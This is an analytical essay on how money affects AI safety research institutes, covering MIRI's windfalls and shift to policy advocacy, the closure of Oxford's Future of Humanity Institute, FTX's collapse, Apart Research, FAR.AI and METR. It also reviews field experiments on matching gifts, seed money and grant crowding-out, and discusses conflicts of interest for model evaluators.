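The failure is weak evidence about whether the project was worth funding. Suppose a project worth funding has a 10 per cent chance of success, a project not worth funding has a 1 per cent chance, and a donor initially thinks the two are equally likely. After a failure, the donor should still think there is a 48 per cent chance that the project was worth funding. A dated record of MIRI's predictions, including the ones that turned out badly, would be more useful. The employee said that the percentage chances of success that MIRI's staff gave projects were usually about right, and a donor could check that claim against the record.

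MIRI's leaders also blame the difficulty of the problem, since they think nearly everyone else's alignment research has gone too slowly too. MIRI could still have had more money than it could use well. If nobody knows how to make progress on a problem, hiring a tenth researcher may be a poor use of money, however important the problem is. Most likely, MIRI made a defensible bet on a very hard problem, and the last few people it hired did little to improve its chance of success.

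### What the gifts of 2021 paid for

The cryptocurrency investor's second gift was in tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The day before MIRI announced that gift, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, unexpectedly gave $4.4 million. The two gifts came to $20 million, nearly three times what MIRI spent that year.

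MIRI's spending then fell from $7.7 million in 2020, the highest of any year so far, to $5.3 million in 2022 (MIRI's own figure is $5.4 million). It was spending less because it had cut back its research and had not decided what to do instead, so its room for more funding was probably close to zero. The investor's limit of $2.5 million a year on his gift until the end of 2024 can't have been the main reason, because at the end of 2021 MIRI had about $14 million apart from that gift, enough for two years at the rate it was spending.

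MIRI did not hire people simply because it could afford them, as a less careful institute might have. Some of its researchers left as it dropped the lines of work that suited them, some tried to rescue parts of the old project, and others explored new ideas. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups, including Redwood Research. MIRI still had a fairly large staff. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles data from tax returns, lists 32 employees for 2022, though such counts often include people who worked for only part of the year.

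Without the two gifts, and with the same spending and other income, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023. In practice, it would have cut spending more deeply or asked donors for help sooner. MIRI says it could go so long without a fundraiser because of both the gifts and its reduced research ambitions. The gifts therefore paid for about two years of searching for a new plan, and then for the start of that plan.

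In 2023 MIRI adopted its new plan, to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. MIRI (2024) explains that its hopes for technical research had fallen further, while the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to listen. MIRI had changed direction before. It began in 2000 by trying to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, turned to making it safe around 2003, spent about 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in such problems, and made mathematical research its focus in 2013.

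At least one MIRI staff member disagreed with the latest change and said so in the announcement. They thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength in the longer run, and that technical work to support safety standards would persuade officials and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

The best-known product of the new plan is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list in 2025. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI considers it too early to judge the book's effect. Public interest in the dangers of AI had been rising since 2023, so much of the attention might have come anyway.

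Keeping so much money in reserve also had a downside. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and others were turning away projects they wanted to support, while MIRI ended the year with $19.7 million. MIRI had no duty to fund those projects, and its donors had not asked it to. But a donor who gave MIRI $1 million in 2021 would probably have done more good by keeping the money until 2023 and giving it to one of those projects.

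### The Future of Humanity Institute

In its early years, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes money as the limit during this period. The staff still published 40 journal papers and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, but they did some of the work only to satisfy the terms of a grant. More unrestricted money might not have increased the number of papers, and would mainly have let the researchers choose better subjects.

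From its foundation until 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received a little over £4 million from its main sources, which were an Oxford research school, an insurance company and private donors. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged.

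At first, FHI grew quickly. It set up a two-year programme for young researchers, offered scholarships to doctoral students, and built teams to study biological risks and AI governance. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, with desks in every available space. Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for most of its existence, considers those its best years.

But FHI could not appoint anyone without the faculty, which had few administrators to handle hiring. In 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI's lead researchers and most of its junior ones gradually left, and it could not replace them. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

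It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", for the work of reading and writing that many emails. At three minutes an email, this is more than 15 hours' work. That would matter little for a grant of £1 million, but it could use up much of the value of a grant of £5,000.

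The best evidence that the faculty was what limited FHI comes from the governance team. The team, then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it has since had great success. Because the same people were working on the same subject under a different administration, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as any of these cases gets, although the governance team may simply have been the strongest part of FHI.

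Sandberg puts some of the blame on FHI itself. It paid too little attention to university politics, sent several messages to other parts of the university that did not have the intended effect, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had outgrown them. Hiring more researchers would have made these management failures worse. Some of the £13.3 million might have done more good if FHI had spent it earlier on people who could maintain good relations with the faculty, although the faculty might have refused those appointments too.

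Sandberg says he is giving his own perspective, and the faculty would probably describe the dispute differently. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, also concludes that the closure appears to have resulted from the faculty's decisions. But it quotes FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's report in support, so it isn't an independent account.

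FHI's selectivity may also have limited its size, independently of the university. Many people applied, but staff often found their interests too narrow, and FHI extended only about 30 per cent of its researchers' first contracts. After FHI closed, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a campus for researchers in Berkeley, considered founding a successor. In the discussion of that proposal, *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, a commenter who had spent time at FHI credited Bostrom with rejecting people who would have contributed a little, but not enough. If the commenter is right, FHI could not have grown much beyond 40 people without changing its character, even with a more helpful faculty.

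Donors would have had trouble spotting the freeze from FHI's accounts, because a large unspent grant can look like prudent saving. The head of the Lightcone project had known about the freeze for a year or two, but only from rumours and private conversations. A funder considering a university institute should ask who has to approve each appointment and how long the last three approvals took. The funder could also release a large grant in stages, making each payment only if the university has allowed the institute to hire.

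Sandberg advises funders that long grants with few restrictions on subject are more valuable than big ones. FHI's history mostly supports this. Its first £1.3 million, spread over about six years, paid for the work it became known for, while much of a later grant ten times as large had no effect.

### Losing a funder

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its Future Fund had supported AI safety and other work meant to protect the long-term future. The fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. In principle, this is a better natural experiment than any windfall, because the money was lost for reasons unconnected with the grantees' work. Some grantees lost money they were counting on for salaries. Others had already received their grants but worried that the bankrupt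 company's creditors would demand the money back.

How much a grantee had to cut depended largely on its reserves. Suppose an institute loses half its income. With six months' reserves, it can continue unchanged for a year while it looks for another funder. With one month's reserves, it can continue for only two months, which is less time than many funders take to reach a decision, so it will have to cut staff before it knows whether it will get new funding.

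The effects of losing FTX's money are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time. Open Philanthropy had also raised its funding bar, so an institute that shrank in 2023 could have done so because of either change. Grantmakers' reports from that year describe many good applications and too little money, which fits both explanations. MIRI, by contrast, had sold the tokens it received from an investor in 2021 soon after they arrived, and it spent 29 per cent more in 2023 than the year before, while others were cutting back.

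Apart Research, which runs short research events for people new to AI safety, came close to running out of money in 2025. It was seeking $954,800, of which $691,200 was for pay, or about $86,400 for each of its eight staff. Apart told a donor that it had been confident of another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than its last grant required. The fund rejected its application. According to Apart, the application was the second-highest rated by the grantmaker who assessed it, but the fund was itself short of money and the request was too large.

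If Apart's account is right, the refusal gave almost no reason to think its work was poor. Apart's mistake was to forecast its income from its own performance without asking how much money the fund had left. Apart had many sources of income, including sponsors, research contracts and several grants of between $90,000 and $400,000, which would normally make an institute safer. But it depended mostly on three funders for general running costs. One had no money to spare, another gave less than Apart had hoped, and replies took longer than expected.

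Some of Apart's donors had taken part in its events and valued them, and Apart could name several people who had gone on to jobs in AI safety. To estimate the value of keeping Apart open, a donor would need to know how many of those people would have entered the field without it, and account for the cost of closing a trained team and later building another. Avoiding that cost can make a small grant to a struggling organisation unusually valuable, but only if the organisation was worth funding before its money ran short.

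### Two organisations that have grown

FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, is trying to grow much faster than MIRI did. In 2023, one of its staff said it could certainly use more money. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had commitments of more than $30 million by the end of 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences.

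FAR.AI planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. It also wanted to start an AI governance team, take on at least 20 fellows a year, and run three large workshops a year instead of two. At $350,000 a person, 30 researchers would cost $10.5 million a year, so $30 million would pay for the research team alone for nearly three years. FAR.AI did not say over how many years it would receive the money.

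The plan will put a lot of pressure on FAR.AI's supervisors. If it takes on 15 new researchers and 20 fellows in the first year, it will have more than two newcomers for each of its 15 existing researchers. MIRI added nine people to a team of 11 over just over two years. If Penrose is right, the quality of FAR.AI's research will probably dip for a while, unless many of the new staff are experienced enough to supervise the fellows.

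By early 2027, anyone will be able to check whether FAR.AI has kept its promises to have 30 researchers and hold a third workshop. Its aim of making three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 is harder to judge, because it has not said what would count as a breakthrough. A funder could ask it now to describe two or three results that would qualify and a few respectable ones that would not.

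Even if FAR.AI does excellent work, the funding may not be the only reason. At least five funders chose FAR.AI because they already thought well of it, so it might have done better than most groups anyway. A fairer test is whether the 15 new researchers do work as good as the first 15 did, and whether the first 15 stay as productive while training them.

METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, had also grown larger than MIRI by 2024. It received $13.6 million that year and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $5.4 million difference would have covered about eight more months of spending at that rate.

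A one-year surplus is normal for a growing institute, because income often jumps in a single year while hiring takes much longer. MIRI spent just 36 per cent of its income in 2017, but two years later its spending had nearly tripled and was higher than its income. So although METR spent only 60 per cent of its income, it did not necessarily have more money than it could use. A donor could learn more from METR's spending over the next two years. If its surplus grew each year while its staff stayed the same size, it would have little room for more funding. If its spending caught up with its income, the surplus would have been money for staff it had not yet hired.

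METR's work also differs from MIRI's. AI companies keep releasing new models for METR to test, using methods its staff have already worked out. An additional engineer can probably be useful there within months, whereas a new engineer's value at MIRI depended on whether an untried theory was correct. The same gift could therefore do much more at one institute than at the other, even if both were equally well managed.

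### What the cases have in common

The quality of the work did not rise or fall in step with the money in any of these cases. MIRI's net assets tripled in 2021 while its spending fell by 12 per cent. FHI received the largest grant in its history two years before its faculty stopped it from hiring. Apart was short of money in a year when, by its own account, it had done better than before. MIRI next needed a research idea that worked, FHI a more willing host, and Apart a funder with money left.

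The cases also suggest that money affects an institute's size sooner than its results. MIRI and FHI each took about two years to roughly double in size or fill their offices. MIRI took another year to learn that its main project had failed, and judging its turn to policy will take longer still. A funder who reviews a large grant after twelve months will mostly learn whether the institute has hired people.

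Two organisations are too few to support a general rule. Even if only three in ten institutes that received a great deal of money later abandoned their main project or closed, two picked at random would both have done so 9 per cent of the time. MIRI and FHI are also not a random sample, because they are among the oldest and most famous groups in the field and both published unusually frank accounts of what went wrong. An institute that spent a windfall on mediocre research and never admitted it would be much harder to study.

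Histories of famous institutes leave out groups that closed before they became well known and groups that never opened because a funder refused them. If several of these would have done excellent work with $500,000, the histories make money look less important than it is. Donors also tend to give most to a group just after it has done something impressive. Part of that success is usually luck, so the group's next few years will often be disappointing even if the money was useful.

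A funder could collect better evidence from its own records. Each year it could list the ten applicants just above its funding line and the ten just below, then compare what all twenty had done three years later. Jacob and Lefgren studied medical researchers in roughly this way, though they had thousands of applications. One round would show little, but several funders who pooled ten years of lists would have well over a thousand applicants to compare. They would have to follow up the applicants they rejected, which few funders now have any reason to do.

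## What is known about raising the money

An institute that has found good candidates but can't pay them can apply to large funders, appeal to individual donors, or both. If a donor has already offered a large sum, the institute can announce it in the appeal as an unconditional gift or as a matching grant, which the donor pays only in proportion to what others give. Economists have compared these two approaches by sending randomly chosen versions of a letter to thousands of people. The experiments did not test AI safety donors, and most of the gifts were small, but the results contradict some of what fundraisers believe.

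### Matching other people's gifts

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) wrote to 50,083 past supporters of an American civil liberties group, leaving out anyone who had given more than $1,000. A third received the group's ordinary appeal. The others received the same letter with a promise that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave.

| Offer | Share who gave | Raised per letter, before the match |
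| --- | --- | --- |
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 for each dollar | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 for each dollar | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 for each dollar | 2.3% | $0.94 |

In Karlan and List's experiment, offering to match donations raised 19 per cent more per letter on average, mainly because more people gave. The differences between the three match ratios were small enough to be chance, although fundraising manuals recommend generous ratios. The match raised 55 per cent more in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had almost no effect in other states. The group raising the money was liberal, and Karlan and List suspect that the local political climate affected how its supporters responded. The 19 per cent average is therefore a poor forecast for other donors.

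*Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, 2011) found only weak evidence that donation matches worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, but lapsed donors either ignored the match or gave less. Some of the gain from matching may also be temporary. Karlan and List mention a Swiss experiment in which students who had been offered a match gave less in the long run than those who had not.

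### Announcing a large gift instead

People who receive a letter offering a match also learn that a wealthy donor believes in the project. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the effect of this news from the effect of the match, with help from the Bavarian State Opera. In June 2006, the opera wrote to its customers about a project that introduces disadvantaged children to music. Huck and Rasul divided 14,000 of the customers into four groups, and the letters to three of the groups mentioned an anonymous donor with €60,000 to give.

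| What the letter said | Average gift | Average received, with any match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the donor | €74 | €74 |
| The donor is giving €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| The donor will add 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| The donor will add €1 per euro | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the gift without offering a match raised the average donation by nearly 80 per cent compared with not mentioning the gift. The full match raised the average donation by only 24 per cent, making it 30 per cent lower than with the announcement alone. Karlan and List compared their match only with an ordinary appeal, so some or all of the 19 per cent increase they found may have come from the news that somebody else had committed money.

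The average gifts slightly exaggerate the harm done by matching, because about 4.2 per cent of people responded to the matches and 3.5 per cent to the announcement, though this difference could be chance. At those rates, a thousand letters would bring in about €4,600 with the announcement, €4,200 with the half match and €3,900 with the full match.

Donors seem to have cared partly about how much the project received. Under the full match, someone who wanted it to receive exactly €132 could give €66 and let the anonymous donor add the rest, while someone who cared only about the size of their own gift would still give €132. The average gift was €92, between the two. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to use a lead gift as it likes should simply announce it. If the lead donor insists on a match, the charity should accept, since a match still brings in more than having no lead donor.

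List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested how large the first gift should be. Their experiment is closer to a small institute's position because it raised money for a new research centre on environmental policy at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households in groups of 500, asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer, and told them that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price.

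| Share already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

Together, the two groups with the most seed money had $3,400 more of it than the two with the least, and their donors gave $2,679 more. Donors may have taken the seed money as a sign of quality, or they may have liked being close to the target. Half the letters promised to return people's money if their group missed its target, and these raised 21 per cent more in total. A similar promise could suit an institute that needs $250,000 for one researcher and has little use for half of it.

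*Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* found that challenge gifts, which a lead donor makes without conditions, increased donations in a field experiment, but matching gifts did not. Karlan and List warn that the estimates in an earlier version of the study were imprecise.

Small institutes rely heavily on people who give far more than $40. Levin, Levitt and List, in *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, studied more than 5,000 wealthy potential donors to a university. Evidence of a programme's quality influenced their giving much more than the price of giving, which a match lowers. They changed how much they gave rather than whether they gave, and often took longer to respond. For an institute with a few dozen such supporters, a respected outsider's review of its research may raise more money than a matching offer.

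### When a match really adds money

A donor who reads that a $1,000 gift will become $2,000 naturally assumes that the gift causes the second $1,000. That is false if the matching donor would have given the whole sum anyway. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* calls it dishonest to offer a match while planning to reach the target regardless. It is less critical of a funder who generously fills the gap after a campaign falls short, but points out that in both cases each extra dollar from the public saves the funder a dollar. It suggests that a funder give first and then challenge others to do the same, which also worked best at the opera.

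Even when a match is genuine, a donor's gift may not bring in any extra matching money, because other donors might have claimed all of it anyway. A donor who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that should expect a $1,000 gift to bring in about $500 of matching money.

The donor should also ask where unclaimed money would go. The match adds money to AI safety if the funder would otherwise spend it on themselves, but if they would give it to another AI safety institute, the match only moves money between the two. That can still be useful if one institute is much better than the other. Giving Multiplier, a matching website Caviola and Greene describe, openly lets donors influence which charities receive its matching funds.

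### From the Tallinn-Evans match to MIRI's 2025 campaign

In late 2010, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, announced the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, would match all gifts made until 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. If donors gave the full $125,000, the institute would receive $250,000, about half its annual spending.

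On the discussion site LessWrong, people announced gifts ranging from £10 to $13,200, and other users upvoted their comments. One man gave the $2,700 in his bank account and then another $850, which started an argument about how much a donor should keep for emergencies. Another donor joked that people had just learned to wait for the next matching challenge. A third, who had made his annual gift a few days before the announcement, made his 2011 gift early to get the match. The challenge therefore probably brought forward some gifts that the institute would have received later anyway.

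In 2015, MIRI replaced its usual match and single target with the five targets described earlier. MIRI said it wanted to show donors how it would use additional money so that they could help choose its course. That information is much more useful to a donor than a matching ratio, but the campaign took work. MIRI wrote 13 articles for it in about two months and promised to answer questions twice a week. The 263 donors whom Soares counted gave an average of $2,400. The campaign was MIRI's largest yet, though the success of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the year before may have helped more than the new format.

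MIRI used matching again in December 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. MIRI estimates that about 350 people gave a total of $1.80 million. The 155 who had given before gave roughly $7,200 each on average, and the 195 new donors gave $3,500.

MIRI's campaign raised $515,000 before 25 December and $1.29 million from that day on, including $582,000 on 31 December. At least $380,000 of the match was still unclaimed when that last day began. MIRI says many donors rallied to secure the match, but 31 December is also the last day Americans can make a gift and deduct it from that year's taxes. There was no comparison group of donors who hadn't heard about the match, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the late giving the match caused.

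On the last day, a gift had a good chance of bringing MIRI matching money it would not otherwise have received, because any unclaimed part of the match was due to go back to Tallinn. In the final count, donors exceeded the match by about $200,000, so MIRI would have received the full match even without any one gift smaller than that. Donors could not have known this in December, since even MIRI's first count, in January, was only just over $1.6 million.

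The Survival and Flourishing Fund might also have given MIRI an ordinary grant if MIRI had not asked for a match. For example, if the fund would have given $1.2 million anyway, the match added only $400,000 to its support, or 25 cents for each dollar matched.

The anonymous donor came forward in January with $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and might have given $500,000 less if the public had given $500,000 more in December. Supporters who believed that the match had doubled their gifts may therefore have mostly reduced the amount this donor gave.

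### When a grant replaces fundraising

A large grant can reduce an institute's other income even if no donor changes their mind, because the institute may stop asking for donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied this with the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. The charities mainly provided social services such as food and shelter. Events such as hurricanes increase both government grants and private gifts, which can hide any fall in gifts that the grants cause, so Andreoni and Payne looked for influences on grants that would not directly affect private giving.

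One study estimated that when a charity received a government grant of $1,000, it spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced gifts by $772. Donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more. Private gifts therefore fell by $727 overall, and the charity was $410 better off, including its savings on fundraising. When the study left out some kinds of charity, donors' own reactions explained up to 30 per cent of the fall, but reduced fundraising still explained most of it.

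MIRI ran no fundraising campaign between 2019 and December 2025. This partly fits the pattern, since the large gifts it received in 2020 and 2021 reduced its need to ask for money. The pause was not necessarily a mistake, because other groups could use what MIRI's supporters might have given. But a funder that wants an institute to grow by the full amount of a grant should ask whether the director plans to keep approaching other donors.

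This is also a reason to use matching grants, apart from any effect they have on the public's willingness to give. An institute that has to raise money to receive a grant can't respond to the grant by raising less. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could set such a condition. The effect may be smaller for private grants to research institutes, whose other donors often take a large funder's approval as a sign of quality.

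### What it costs to raise money

Andreoni and Payne's figures imply that an extra dollar spent on fundraising brought in more than $5. Many economists would expect a charity to keep spending until the return was much lower, but managers and donors both tend to dislike fundraising costs. The $5 is also the return to one charity, so if the money would otherwise have gone to a similar charity, donors as a whole gained very little from the appeal.

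Finding new supporters by post is much less profitable. List and Lucking-Reiley's letters brought in $5,509, but the centre had to return some of it, and lost more than $1,000 after paying for the mailing list, printing, postage and labour. They considered this better than average for a mailing to people who had never given before. Charities expect to profit when new donors give again in later years. Two weeks earlier, they had used the same mailing list to raise money for a veterans' charity and received $188 from 3,000 letters.

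*On running fundraisers for weird charities* reports a common belief that friends and relatives are less willing to support unusual causes, and quotes someone who thought it obviously impossible to raise money from them for MIRI, an AI safety institute. Such institutes may find strangers even harder to win over, and will probably do better with people who already follow their work.

The main cost of raising money at a small institute is usually staff time. A researcher who costs $250,000 a year and works 1,800 hours costs about $140 an hour, so a 40-hour application costs $5,600. If the application has a one-in-four chance of success, it is well worth making for a $100,000 grant, which has an expected value of $25,000, but not for a $15,000 grant, which has an expected value of $3,750. A funder should also count the cost of the applications it rejects. If four institutes each spend 40 hours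 applying for the same $100,000 grant, they use $22,400 of staff time in total.

When an institute can't replace the person applying for a grant, it loses more than the salary it pays for the time spent applying. If the founder supplies most of the research ideas, grant money can't make up for the week of research she missed while filling in the budget form. The institute could hire someone else to write most of its applications, and funders could start with a two-page proposal and ask only the most promising applicants for more.

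Large gifts usually take less work per dollar, which helps explain why directors spend so much time on a few rich people. If MIRI's 2025 campaign took one staff member a full year, at Forethought's cost of $325,000 a person, it cost 18 cents for each dollar the public gave. At the same rate, Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million would have cost less than two cents per dollar even if it took a thousand hours of meetings and paperwork.

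### A few large funders or many small donors

Many small donors can provide steadier income than a few large ones. Suppose two funders each pay half of an institute's budget, and each has an 80 per cent chance of renewing. The institute has a 32 per cent chance of losing half its income and a 4 per cent chance of losing all of it. If 300 equal donors each have the same chance of renewing, the institute will almost certainly keep between 75 and 85 per cent of its income. The average loss is 20 per cent in both cases, but with 300 donors the director can plan for it.

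Real donors are less equal and less independent than this. About 50 of MIRI's 350 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 averaged $1,000, those 50 gave about five-sixths of the public total. Many of MIRI's supporters hold cryptocurrency, so their wealth rises and falls together.

An institute that receives a gift of cryptocurrency can avoid a later fall in its price by selling it immediately, as MIRI did in 2021, but it can't control when the next gift arrives. A gift of $20 million would support spending of $5 million a year if a similar one came every four years, but only $2.5 million a year if the next took eight. Institutes are safer using such money for temporary projects or reserves, and funding permanent jobs from income that doesn't depend on another boom. The same applies to gifts of shares in AI companies, including any from Anthropic's staff.

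Small donors can seldom investigate an institute as thoroughly as a large funder can, so they may copy the large funder's choice or give to whoever writes the best appeal. But a large funder can influence an institute without meaning to, because a director who needs its next grant may avoid research the funder dislikes. An institute could get some of the benefits of both with two or three large funders who judge it independently and enough smaller donors to survive the loss of one large funder. A year's reserves would also make it easier to refuse a grant with bad conditions.

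### Money from the companies an institute evaluates

An institute that tests AI companies' models has to be especially careful about who funds it. If one of those companies pays half the budget, the staff know their salaries depend on it, and the institute might delay an embarrassing report or choose an easier test without any threat from the company. Even if it does neither, outsiders have good reason to doubt a favourable result.

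Taking the money through a foundation may not remove the conflict of interest. A critical report on OpenAI's models, for example, could reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company. An Anthropic employee who gives personally has no formal power over an evaluator, but much of that employee's wealth may depend on the products being evaluated. A former employee who has sold every share has much less of a conflict, though they may still feel some loyalty to old colleagues.

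These conflicts matter less for an institute that proves theorems than for an evaluator whose opinion might delay a product. A rule against all money with links to AI companies would exclude many of the field's largest donors. An evaluator could instead refuse money from the companies it tests and their foundations, limit how much of its budget comes from any one company's staff, and publish its sources of income with each report. It should also have the right to publish without the approval of the companies it tests. For an evaluator, $1 million from people with no stake in AI may be worth considerably more than $1 million from an AI company, because it can accept their money without weakening its findings.

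### What a successful campaign says about need

At the end of 2025, MIRI's campaign had raised 57 per cent of its goal. Two later gifts brought the total to about $16.3 million, or 2.7 times the goal. The public supplied only 11 per cent of that total. The total rose because one very rich person decided to give, not because MIRI had found a better use for $10 million.

The experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. The Florida research centre needed each computer equally, but people gave more than five times as much towards a computer when the centre already had most of the money for it. At the opera, donors had bought more tickets than non-donors and attended more recently, but they had paid about the same per ticket and lived in areas with similar rents. People gave because they were attached to the opera, and their apparent wealth made little difference. The amount an AI safety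 institute raises probably also depends on how many people feel attached to it, how rich they are, and how well it asks.

Success in raising donations is some evidence of an institute's quality when the donors know the work. If researchers at other institutes give their own money, they may have seen something that a funder missed. Repeated gifts from people who read the annual accounts are more informative than a rush of gifts after a bestselling book. But neither enthusiasm for past work nor a failed campaign shows whether the institute can use more money. A campaign may fail because the work is valuable but hard to explain, or because the usual donors had a bad year.

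A donor can learn more by asking what the institute would do differently if the campaign failed. Apart Research said it might have to close. MIRI missed its $6 million goal and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money to protect its runway. Until the large gifts arrived, the most immediate effect of the shortfall was therefore on staff time, and a donor would have had to ask MIRI which work the fundraising would displace.
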